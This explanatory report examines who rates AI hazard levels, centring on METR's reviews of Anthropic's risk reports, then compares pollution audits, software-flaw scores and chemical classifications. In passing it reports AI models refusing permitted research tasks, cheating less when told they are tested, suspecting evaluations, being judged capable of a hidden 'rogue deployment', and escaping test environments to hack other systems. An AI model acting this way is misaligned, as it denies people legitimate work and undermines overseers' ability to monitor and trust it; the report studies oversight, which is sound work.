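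A model can also score low because it is unwilling to do a task. In one Anthropic experiment, Claude improved existing methods of making models misbehave but would not invent new ones. Staff noticed this only three days later, when they read through the work. Anyone who looked only at the results might have concluded that Claude lacked the ability.

In biology, testers also have to decide which abilities matter. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments put too much weight on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people supposedly cannot learn from text. Brent and McKelvey think this assumption and inadequate benchmarks may create a false sense of security. Anthropic uses several kinds of evidence, including trials that compare people working with and without a model. But an average improvement in such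 a trial does not show whether the model let anyone do something they could not do before.

Grading is also difficult because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by any available means. On impossible coding tasks, the model cheated significantly less when the instructions said it was being tested for cheating. In its written reasoning, it often explained that the test called for not cheating. The version without this training showed no significant change.

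Suppose a model suspects in 95 of 100 runs that it is being tested. To find out whether this suspicion made the model behave better, testers would need to compare those runs with runs in which it showed no suspicion, and they would have only five. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* now includes a level for tracking models' stealth and situational awareness.

A model's written reasoning is one of the few ways a rater can notice such suspicion. It is less reliable if training has rewarded or penalised the model for what it writes there, because the model may learn to produce reasoning that looks good. Anthropic found that errors had exposed this reasoning to the scoring system in some training episodes, ranging from 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.1% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had believed that it had removed almost all sources of the problem, but then found more.

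## What do outside reviewers of AI risk ratings find, and how independent are they?

Few outsiders have seen enough of an AI developer's evidence to judge its ratings. The evaluation group METR has come closest, with five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. In the latest three, METR accepted the level of risk Anthropic had chosen but criticised the evidence or how Anthropic had described it.

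| METR's review | Anthropic's rating | METR on the rating | METR on the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May 2026 | Risk from automated R&D "very low" | Agreed | Inadequate to establish the rating |
| 20 October 2026 | Risk from misalignment "low" | Best guess was to agree | Far from adequate to rule out misalignment confidently |
| 5 November 2026 | Risk from automated R&D "low", early-warning threshold not crossed | Agreed on the risk, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold | The private figures were closer to the threshold than the public wording suggested |

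### Agreement on the level, doubts about the evidence

The May review covered the risk that a model could automate research and development in some field and so contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic had based its "very low" rating partly on a survey of how its own staff used Claude Opus 4.6. METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". People also judge their own productivity badly. In a trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower.

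METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had relied only on Anthropic's report. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. A lack of reports is reasonable evidence about a model that anyone can use, but it would be much weaker evidence about one that only Anthropic's staff could use.

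METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, so it reviewed both the original and the planned revision. It published the two reviews separately and told readers to rely on the review of the original. In March, METR (2026) had also reviewed two versions of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Reviews of the original text are useful because someone who reads only the revised report can't tell how weak the first version was.

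In October, Jurkovic and colleagues accepted Anthropic's "low" rating only as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and were not confident that the methods behind the rating would have detected a higher risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

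A rating that depends on models having limited capabilities should be reviewed whenever the models improve. Two weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

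These figures lie on both sides of Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which its models cross if progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause. In its public August report, Anthropic said AI had sped up progress significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version, which had a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

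Anthropic's public statement matched its central estimate but did not show how close that estimate was to the threshold of two. If 1.9 is the middle of METR's own range, there is a little under a 50% chance that the true figure exceeds two. A rater who acts at a 10% probability would have declared the threshold crossed, while one who waits until a crossing is more likely than not would not have.

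Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, thinks the models have crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, also quotes Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public. In it, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The wording may have been less reassuring than in August because American law makes companies liable for misleading investors in such a filing, but Anthropic's evidence may also have changed in the nearly three months between the two statements.

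METR published its verdict 113 days after 15 July, the date of the models it reviewed, and 83 days after Anthropic's own report. An outside review that takes this long can still correct the record, but it comes too late to give much early warning.

### METR's access, money and staff

METR does not own the models it reviews and takes no cash from their developers. But it depends on Anthropic for access and for permission to publish confidential evidence, so it is only partly independent.

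The October reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal risk report and called their review "relatively lightweight". For the November assessment, a METR team equivalent to 2.5 full-time staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team still lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

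Anthropic announced broader terms on 15 October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it promises a METR team "employee-like access" and says that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the team has six members, with company hardware, office space and nearly the same permissions as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff.

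Critics doubt that better access makes METR a real check. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that a bank cannot opt out of legally required supervision, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. Gyges adds that METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. The legal objection is sound, and goodwill does not answer it. The difference in staff matters less for reviewing a single risk report than for monitoring a company's daily conduct, but Amodei's proposal included daily monitoring.

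One of Gyges's two objections about money is that METR refuses payment but accepts free tokens, the units in which AI companies measure and sell the use of their models. Gyges values these tokens in the millions of dollars. METR acknowledges that companies have provided access and tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. In the November assessment, METR mostly used Anthropic's tokens to analyse data. Tokens used to examine Anthropic are more like a covered expense than a fee, but that isn't true of tokens that support METR's other research.

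The other objection concerns a $10 million grant to METR from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, had funded that programme. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Even if that total includes the grant, the grant makes up only about a seventh of it. A funder two steps away also has little control over what METR writes.

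The personal ties are harder to dismiss. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic. Few people can do this work and most of them know one another, which explains the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it.

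All of this gives METR reasons to be lenient, but doesn't show that it has been. METR has publicly criticized Anthropic's evidence, which suggests that it isn't simply protecting its access. However, a reviewer could be strict about the evidence and still accept too low a risk rating, and readers have no second review of the same confidential material to compare with METR's.

### The right to publish

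Anthropic had more formal power over METR's October review than over its November assessment, but removed far more from the second:

| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | Anthropic's internal risk report | The private report, other internal data and staff |
| Anthropic's rights | To veto publication or redact any part | To redact non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

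In October, METR made minor changes to a draft after Anthropic commented on it, but kept its conclusions. In November, METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but not most of the best evidence for them. Anthropic described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

That is a plausible reason, since details of how AI speeds up research would be valuable to a rival. But readers need the same details to judge how close Anthropic is to its threshold.

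METR's terms allow it to disclose whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that some evidence is missing and can be suitably sceptical. But METR warned that it could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what they covered.

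In its first review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) found the report's redactions justified on balance. But in its May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR did not consider whether Anthropic was right to withhold the non-public evidence.

The amount of redaction is a poor measure of independence, because a company will want to remove more from a review when the reviewer has seen more of its secrets. But redaction does make readers rely more on the reviewer. Anyone can compare much of the October review with Anthropic's public report, while readers have to rely heavily on METR's word for the November conclusions. METR's funding and friendships therefore matter more for the November assessment, even though it was the more thorough of the two.

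Outsiders cannot tell whether the redacted evidence strengthens or weakens the case that AI R&D is accelerating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that it has a stronger case for acceleration than it could publish. He notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, and he wants Congress to subpoena the full report. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

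Cotra (2026) objected to this kind of arrangement in September, before the assessment appeared. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* argued that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" was premature because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. An auditor can confirm that a company followed a standard, but without one the public gets only the auditor's opinion. Cotra would rather companies publish the evidence so that many people can argue about what it means.

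METR has been modest about its role. After its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude, it stated in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. In October 2025 it said its review practices would not hold up against a developer that tried to game them. News reports can leave out such qualifications. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) attributed the November finding simply to "an independent monitoring group".

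### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also depend on a company's staff to explain its systems and point out problems. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

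The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, because someone whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share more than the rules allow. Even if OpenAI's account is right, employees may now be more careful about what they tell METR, especially if they are unsure what they are allowed to share. An evaluator would have trouble noticing this, since it can't know what people have decided not to mention.

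METR continued to publish work on OpenAI after the dismissals. On 22 October it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Much of that work may have taken place before the dismissals, so it is weak evidence of how freely staff have spoken since.

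### Ratings of whole companies

For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). It examined whether AI agents working inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm on purpose. It concluded that they plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing.

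That statement is more alarming than any a company has attached to its own rating, but it describes the companies as a group. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR gave each participant a private report, and the participants approved which non-public evidence METR could release. Including four companies makes METR less dependent on any one of them, but it also gives all four a say in what the public learns.

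Other organisations grade companies without needing their consent. The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in advanced AI development, publishes an *AI Safety Index* in which a panel of experts assigns letter grades. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI (C) and Google DeepMind (C−). No company scored above a D for planning against existential risks. SaferAI, a French non-profit, scores how well companies' published frameworks manage risk. That month it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, and rated none of them better than "weak".

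These graders rely mostly on public documents, so they can publish what they like but miss what companies keep private. Both ranked Anthropic first in July 2025, when neither could have known that biological filters were missing from its contractors' platforms.

Unlike a hazard rating, the grades also don't measure how dangerous a model is. A company with an excellent framework could still build a very dangerous one. Anthropic's C+ therefore neither supports nor contradicts its "low" rating for Mythos 5.

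### Proposals for auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes audits that combine METR's access with the scorecards' freedom. Auditors would securely access confidential information to check a developer's safety claims and compare its practices with agreed standards. The paper defines four "AI Assurance Levels" based on how much confidence an audit should give. At Level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and take much of the company's information on trust. At Level 4, they verify the company's claims continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. The paper recommends Level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

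With a published assurance level, readers could see how far to trust a verdict, which METR currently has to explain in prose. METR's October review was based on a single internal document and would probably not reach Level 1. The November assessment was much more thorough, but half a person-year of work could not have ruled out deliberate deception by the company, which the highest levels are meant to rule out.

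Anthropic has begun to use several evaluators, including SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others. Under its criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's team uses Anthropic's offices and hardware, so it only loosely meets the condition of operational independence. Several evaluators could check one another's work if they examined the same evidence, but much less if each covered a separate risk.

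### Governments

A government can demand access to a model even when the developer would prefer to refuse. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's exemption for research covers such testing. The Commission's powers do not include rating models on a public scale of danger.

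The United States has acted faster and with less explanation. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department separately used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, then allowed them back on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

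A forced withdrawal implies that officials thought the danger was high, but it doesn't give outsiders a rating to compare with Anthropic's own. The models were available again nineteen days later, and the public had no rating to show how much the risk had changed. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, have pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but that pledge doesn't commit them to publishing the findings.

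Three proposals before Congress would each go further, creating a regulator in the Commerce Department, setting up evaluations and letting the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. Under the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies, much as METR's staff do now, but the companies could not make them leave. Most of that act's measures would take 18 months to start. None of the three proposals was law as of 4 December.

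Britain's AI Security Institute comes closer to public rating because it publishes some of its test results. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it reported that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This measurement is independent and uncomfortable for Anthropic, but the institute does not convert such results into an overall risk rating. No government yet publishes an independent rating of an AI model's danger, so the closest substitute is METR's opinion of the level Anthropic chose.

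## What happens when an interested party and an independent one rate the same thing?

Nuclear accidents, outbreaks, asteroids and AI models differ in much more than who rates them, so comparing their histories cannot isolate the effect of the rater. A better comparison keeps the hazard the same and changes only the rater, or what the rater stands to gain. Economists ran such a trial with polluting factories in India. Auditors reported far more honestly when the factories no longer chose and paid them and someone checked their work.

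In several other fields, an interested party and an outside body have rated the same things thousands of times. They disagree in many cases, but the interested party does not reliably give the lower rating, and it is often unclear who was right.

### A randomised trial of pollution auditors

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily must submit an environmental audit every year. The factory normally chooses the auditor and pays the fee. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. Although the factory does not rate itself, the auditor depends on it for money and so is not an independent rater.

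The rules barred auditors from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to withdraw the certificate of any auditor who filed false reports. But the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors had probably not taken all the readings they reported.

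Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was 473 factories, mostly textile plants, around Gujarat's two largest cities. They randomly chose about half for the new system, which ran for the audits of 2009 and 2010:

| | Existing system (240 factories) | New system (233 factories) |
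|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory | A central pool |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees; in 2010, between 35,000 and 52,500 depending on accuracy |
| Spot checks that auditors knew about | None | A random 20% of readings |

Staff from engineering colleges did the spot checks. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. Late in the second year they also re-measured pollution at a sample of factories under the existing system, whose auditors did not know this could happen. The researchers could therefore compare reported pollution with a second measurement in both groups. These are the results for all pollutants together, worked out from their estimates:

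| | Existing system: reported | Existing system: re-measured | New system: reported | New system: re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |
| Readings just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 37% | 10% | 18% | 9% |

Under the existing system, 29% of readings falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new system cut that share by about four-fifths. On average, auditors under the existing system reported pollution 0.30 standard deviations too low. For one common measure of organic pollution in waste water, that is about 62 milligrams per litre, or about twice the legal limit of 30. The new system removed nearly 70% of this gap.

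The invented numbers were most obvious in the readings for airborne particles. Auditors chosen by the factory reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, but 59% were over it in the second measurement. The auditors also placed 73% of plants in the narrow band just below the limit, where only 19% belonged.

The auditors sometimes overstated pollution too, as the second measurement found more very clean chimneys than they had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper to write down a number just under the limit than to measure a very low one. The existing system therefore produced careless ratings as well as lenient ones.

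The result does not come from better auditors joining the new system. In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when the researchers had assigned it to the factory. The evidence is weaker when the researchers also take the second measurement into account, because the estimated improvement within each firm is not statistically significant, although it is similar in size to the one for assigned auditors generally.

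### Lower emissions, and the parts of the package

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system. The reduction came from the dirtiest factories and was nearly all in water pollution. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

The way penalties were applied probably explains this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases above ten times the limit. The size of the fall is less certain than its direction, because a few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of it. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11.

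The trial cannot show which part of the new system mattered, because the researchers simultaneously changed who chose the auditor, who paid, how much they paid and whether anyone checked the auditor's work. They expected these parts to depend on one another. An auditor who wants the factory's business next year has a reason to be lenient even if spot checks are possible, and an auditor whom nobody checks can take a higher fee without doing better work.

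Some results hint at the effects of the separate parts. Reported pollution in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began in 2010, but the researchers did not randomise the bonus. Auditors who had recently been spot-checked also became more accurate at factories under the existing system, perhaps because they realised that someone might check those too. Nobody tested a central pool without spot checks. The trial therefore only partly supports proposals, such as the one by Kalkar and colleagues for AI, to separate whoever pays for an evaluation from whoever conducts it.

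The method works best when there are many ratings. An audit team could cover up to 15 factories a year. If each factory's report had an independent 20% chance of a spot check, a team with 15 factories had a 96% chance that at least one report would be checked. Checkers have far fewer chances with an AI developer that publishes a few risk reports a year, or a country that has one serious nuclear accident in decades.

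The false reports were also visible because there were many ratings to compare. When 73% of factories are rated just below a limit, something is wrong with the ratings, but a single rating just below a threshold may be accurate. Anthropic's private estimate of its research speed-up is a single number, so the fact that it falls just under the company's threshold is not by itself evidence of bias.

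Spot checks could still be useful for rare catastrophes if they test the evidence instead of the outcome. An outside evaluator could repeat a random fifth of a developer's tests, and a regulator could re-measure what a nuclear operator's sensors recorded. These checks would show whether the rater had reported the evidence honestly, but not whether the rater had drawn the right conclusion about a disaster that has never happened.

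The trial also lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that checkers might eventually collude with auditors. The trial gives no evidence about delay, because auditors reported on a fixed schedule.

### Credit ratings and competition for clients

Credit-rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest when the company issuing debt pays for its rating. Strobl and Xia (2011), cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared ratings of the same companies from an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. This suggests that payment contributed to the difference, but the difference alone does not show which agency was right.

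Griffin and Tang (2011) came closer to measuring accuracy. They compared two teams inside one agency that judged collateralised debt obligations (bundles of debts resold to investors). The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more commercially minded team that assigned them, and the gap between the teams predicted later downgrades. Downgrades are still the agency's own opinion, but they at least reflect later information. People who rate the risk of rare disasters seldom get that kind of feedback.

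Competition does not necessarily make paid raters more careful. In Gujarat, auditors competed hard on price, and a reputation for leniency could help them win clients. Duflo and colleagues think raters in a market with few firms have more reason to protect their reputations, but they add that recent American experience shows this incentive is not enough to keep reports reliable. Their trial did not vary the number of competitors, so it did not measure the effect of competition.

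### Severity scores for software flaws

Tens of thousands of software flaws have severity ratings from two different raters. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly recorded flaw an identifier, and the flaw usually also receives a severity score from 0 to 10. A rater calculates the score by answering eight questions, such as whether an attacker needs a password or needs the victim to click on something. The organisation that registers the flaw can submit a score. This organisation is often the software's vendor, but it can also be a security researcher or an open-source project. The National Vulnerability Database, run by the US standards agency NIST, traditionally added its own score. Companies and governments use these scores to decide which flaws to fix first.

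*The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared submitters' scores with the database's for flaws that both had scored by January 2025. The scores differed for 26,931 of 43,997 flaws, or 61%. An earlier comparison, Baines's *Who to Trust?*, found conflicts in 56% of almost 25,000 flaws.

A vendor has an obvious reason to prefer a low score for its own product. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless write that vendors who disagree with the database tend to score flaws 1.2 points higher. That number needs care. It is the amount that being a vendor adds in a regression whose starting point is 1.48 points *below* the database. Adding the two gives a vendor's score about 0.3 points below the database's. The same sum for other submitters gives:

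| Who submitted the score | Gap if the database scored first | Gap if the submitter scored first |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Computer emergency response team | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Open-source project | −1.4 | −1.8 |
| Security researcher | −2.6 | −1.8 |

These gaps cover only flaws where the two scores differ, and they leave out a small adjustment for the length of the flaw's description. The regression explains only about 12% of the variation, and some organisations belong to more than one category. But the pattern is not what simple self-interest would predict. Emergency response teams do not generally sell the software they rate, yet their gap is about the same as the vendors'. Researchers, who might gain attention from a severe discovery, give scores furthest below the database's.

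A better explanation is that the database's analysts often know less than vendors. They told Zhang and colleagues that when key details are missing, they may have to assume the worst case. A vendor may know that a default security feature makes an attack harder.

NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc* (2025) found 76.6% agreement between NIST's ratings and those of GitHub, a company that hosts software projects. For one flaw, GitHub answered that an attack would be difficult, need extensive privileges and depend on a user's help. NIST's analyst found no evidence of these obstacles and gave the more severe answer to all three questions. The independent score was therefore higher, though not necessarily more accurate.

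Some ratings can be checked against a known answer. Baines looked at two kinds of website flaw that attackers can exploit only if a user does something, so a score that assumes otherwise is wrong. The database's main scores, nearly all from the independent rater NIST, had this error in 1.1% of cases, compared with 15% for scores from other sources. The error makes a flaw look more severe, so vendors who made it were acting against their apparent interest. VulnCheck, the security company that published the analysis, offers its own corrected scores and therefore has a commercial reason to draw attention to errors.

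Zhang and colleagues also asked two analysts who had carried out real attacks to score the flaws they had used. One flaw was in runC, a program for running software in isolated containers. The analysts concluded that an attacker needed full administrator rights inside the container. The ratings in the database and from two Linux suppliers had listed no special rights as necessary, and a third supplier's rating had listed only low-level rights. If the analysts were right, the interested and independent raters had all overstated the danger on this point.

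Part of the disagreement comes from each rater's own inconsistency. Zhang and colleagues found 159 groups of Microsoft flaws with the same description, type and affected product. Microsoft gave different ratings within 75 of the groups, and the database did so within 62. Some flaws in a group may have differed in ways the descriptions left out, but a rater that cannot reproduce its own ratings will often disagree with another rater, whatever their interests.

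These scores do not predict how much damage a flaw will cause, and neither comparison checked them against later attacks. They are more useful as a reason for caution in interpreting disagreements over rare hazards, because an outsider who assumes the worst will usually give a higher rating than a better-informed owner, even if the owner is honest.

### The database's retreat in 2026

In April 2026 NIST stopped routinely assigning severity scores to flaws that the submitter had already scored. NIST (2026) explained that submissions had risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and were nearly a third higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. In 2025 it had added details such as severity scores to almost 42,000 flaws, 45% more than in any previous year, but could not clear a backlog that began in early 2024. Users can email NIST to request a separate score, but for most flaws that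 arrive with a score, the submitter's is now the only one in the database.

This change makes it harder to tell whether ratings are improving. Zhang and colleagues report that after January 2025, the share of submitters whose typical flaw was scored differently in the database on at least one question fell from 48% to 16%. But they counted a flaw as an agreement when only the submitter had scored it, so the share also falls when NIST scores fewer flaws. Descriptions became longer over the same period, which may have produced some real agreement.

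NIST's workload has kept growing. In November, Abdullahi (*2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, 2026) reported that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded that year. At its 2025 pace, NIST could have added details to about two-fifths of them.

*AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) describes a batch of 55 entries from a single source. The security company JFrog found that AI had invented 54 of them, yet they reached the official database. One entry in the batch had the maximum score of 10. Readers who trust an official database may trust such entries more than they should.

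Poireault (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* that NIST asked in August for advice on modernising the database, including how to use AI and automation, with replies due by 13 October. Automation could make a second rating practical again. So far, a lack of staff has weakened independent scoring more than pressure from vendors has.

### Chemical classifications in the European Union

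Companies in the European Union must classify the hazards of the chemicals they sell, for example as irritating to skin or toxic to aquatic life. Some substances also have an official "harmonised" classification. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) handles proposals for these classifications through its Risk Assessment Committee (ECHA, 2025). If a substance has no harmonised classification, companies must classify it themselves (Northern Ireland Assembly, *Assessment of impact DfE*).

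*Fulfilling the criteria for CLP classification* notes that most of the legal duties it examined concern substances that companies classify themselves. It suggests that this may protect people better, though companies that reach different conclusions about the same substance may then follow different rules.

Official and company ratings make a poor comparison because companies must adopt a harmonised classification once one exists. ECHA's *Forum REF-6 Project Report* (2019) covers inspections of chemical mixtures across Europe, which included checks on whether companies do this. A commentary on the report, *Is industry really classifying and labelling hazardous mixtures incorrectly*, quotes its finding that 2,483 classifications (93%) matched the official one and 188 (7%) did not.

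The 7% measures how often companies failed to copy an official classification, not how they would have rated the substance on their own. It also does not show whether the mismatches were stricter or more lenient than the official classification because, according to the commentary, the inspectors' questionnaire was ambiguous about companies that had listed extra hazards. ECHA warns that the inspections do not necessarily represent the whole market.

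Companies often classify the same substance differently. When ECHA opened its public inventory of classifications, it acknowledged such differences and said it had not checked the quality of the entries (ECHA, 2012). Most substances now have numerous classifications, according to DGUV's *Classification and Labelling Inventory (C&L)*. DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, says the differences can have legitimate causes, such as impurities or a different physical form, but does not rule out mistakes caused by missing data. The inventory does not normally give the reasons for a difference, so a reader cannot tell whether a milder rating reflects a purer product or a more lenient company.

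Independent raters can also disagree with each other. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the WHO, and the EU's committees sometimes classify the same substance differently. *A modular strategy for the testing and assessment of non-genotoxic carcinogens* attributes this mostly to their different tasks, criteria and information. IARC uses only published data and tends to classify a substance based on one positive study. The EU's committees weigh positive, borderline and negative results together, and they also see unpublished industry data.

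That extra data could make the EU's rating more accurate, or more favourable to the companies that supplied it. Cancers can take decades to appear and usually have several possible causes, so later cases rarely show which is true. Ratings of rare catastrophes have the same problem. Without outcomes to check, it is hard to tell whether a gap between an owner's rating and an outsider's reflects the owner's interests, different evidence, or a different rule about how much evidence is enough.

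## Do costly obligations make raters slower to assign a high level?

Any rater who expects a high level to trigger expensive obligations has a reason to wait for stronger evidence, as the F / (F + M) rule implies. Evidence from disease outbreaks and Chinese air pollution broadly supports this, although most of it concerns whether people reported honestly, not how long they waited. Because AI developers write their own criteria, they can also respond by changing what a level means or what it requires.

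### Formal duties and other people's reactions

A high level can bring burdens beyond the duties written into the scale, because governments, customers and the press may react in ways that no rule requires.

| Scale | What the rules require at a high level | How others may react | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| INES | Nothing | Public alarm and press attention | The operator and its country |
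| Torino | Nothing; formal notices and mission planning depend on separate criteria | Press attention, time on large telescopes | Observatories and space agencies |
| PHEIC | WHO issues recommendations, which bind no state | Trade and travel bans, but also aid | The state with the outbreak |
| AI capability thresholds | Stronger safeguards before release and, at OpenAI's Critical level, during development | Worried regulators, but also impressed customers | The developer |

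INES imposes no formal duties, yet Japan took a month to rate Fukushima at Level 7, so such duties cannot be the only cause of delay. The best-documented reason was one official's high standard of proof, rather than the consequences of the rating.

Who bears the consequences of a rating (last column) affects where a delay is likely to occur. WHO declares a PHEIC, but the affected state suffers the travel bans and also controls much of the early evidence. The prospect of travel bans may therefore delay the state's first report more than WHO's declaration. An AI developer, by contrast, both sets the rating and bears its consequences.

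### Travel bans after a declaration

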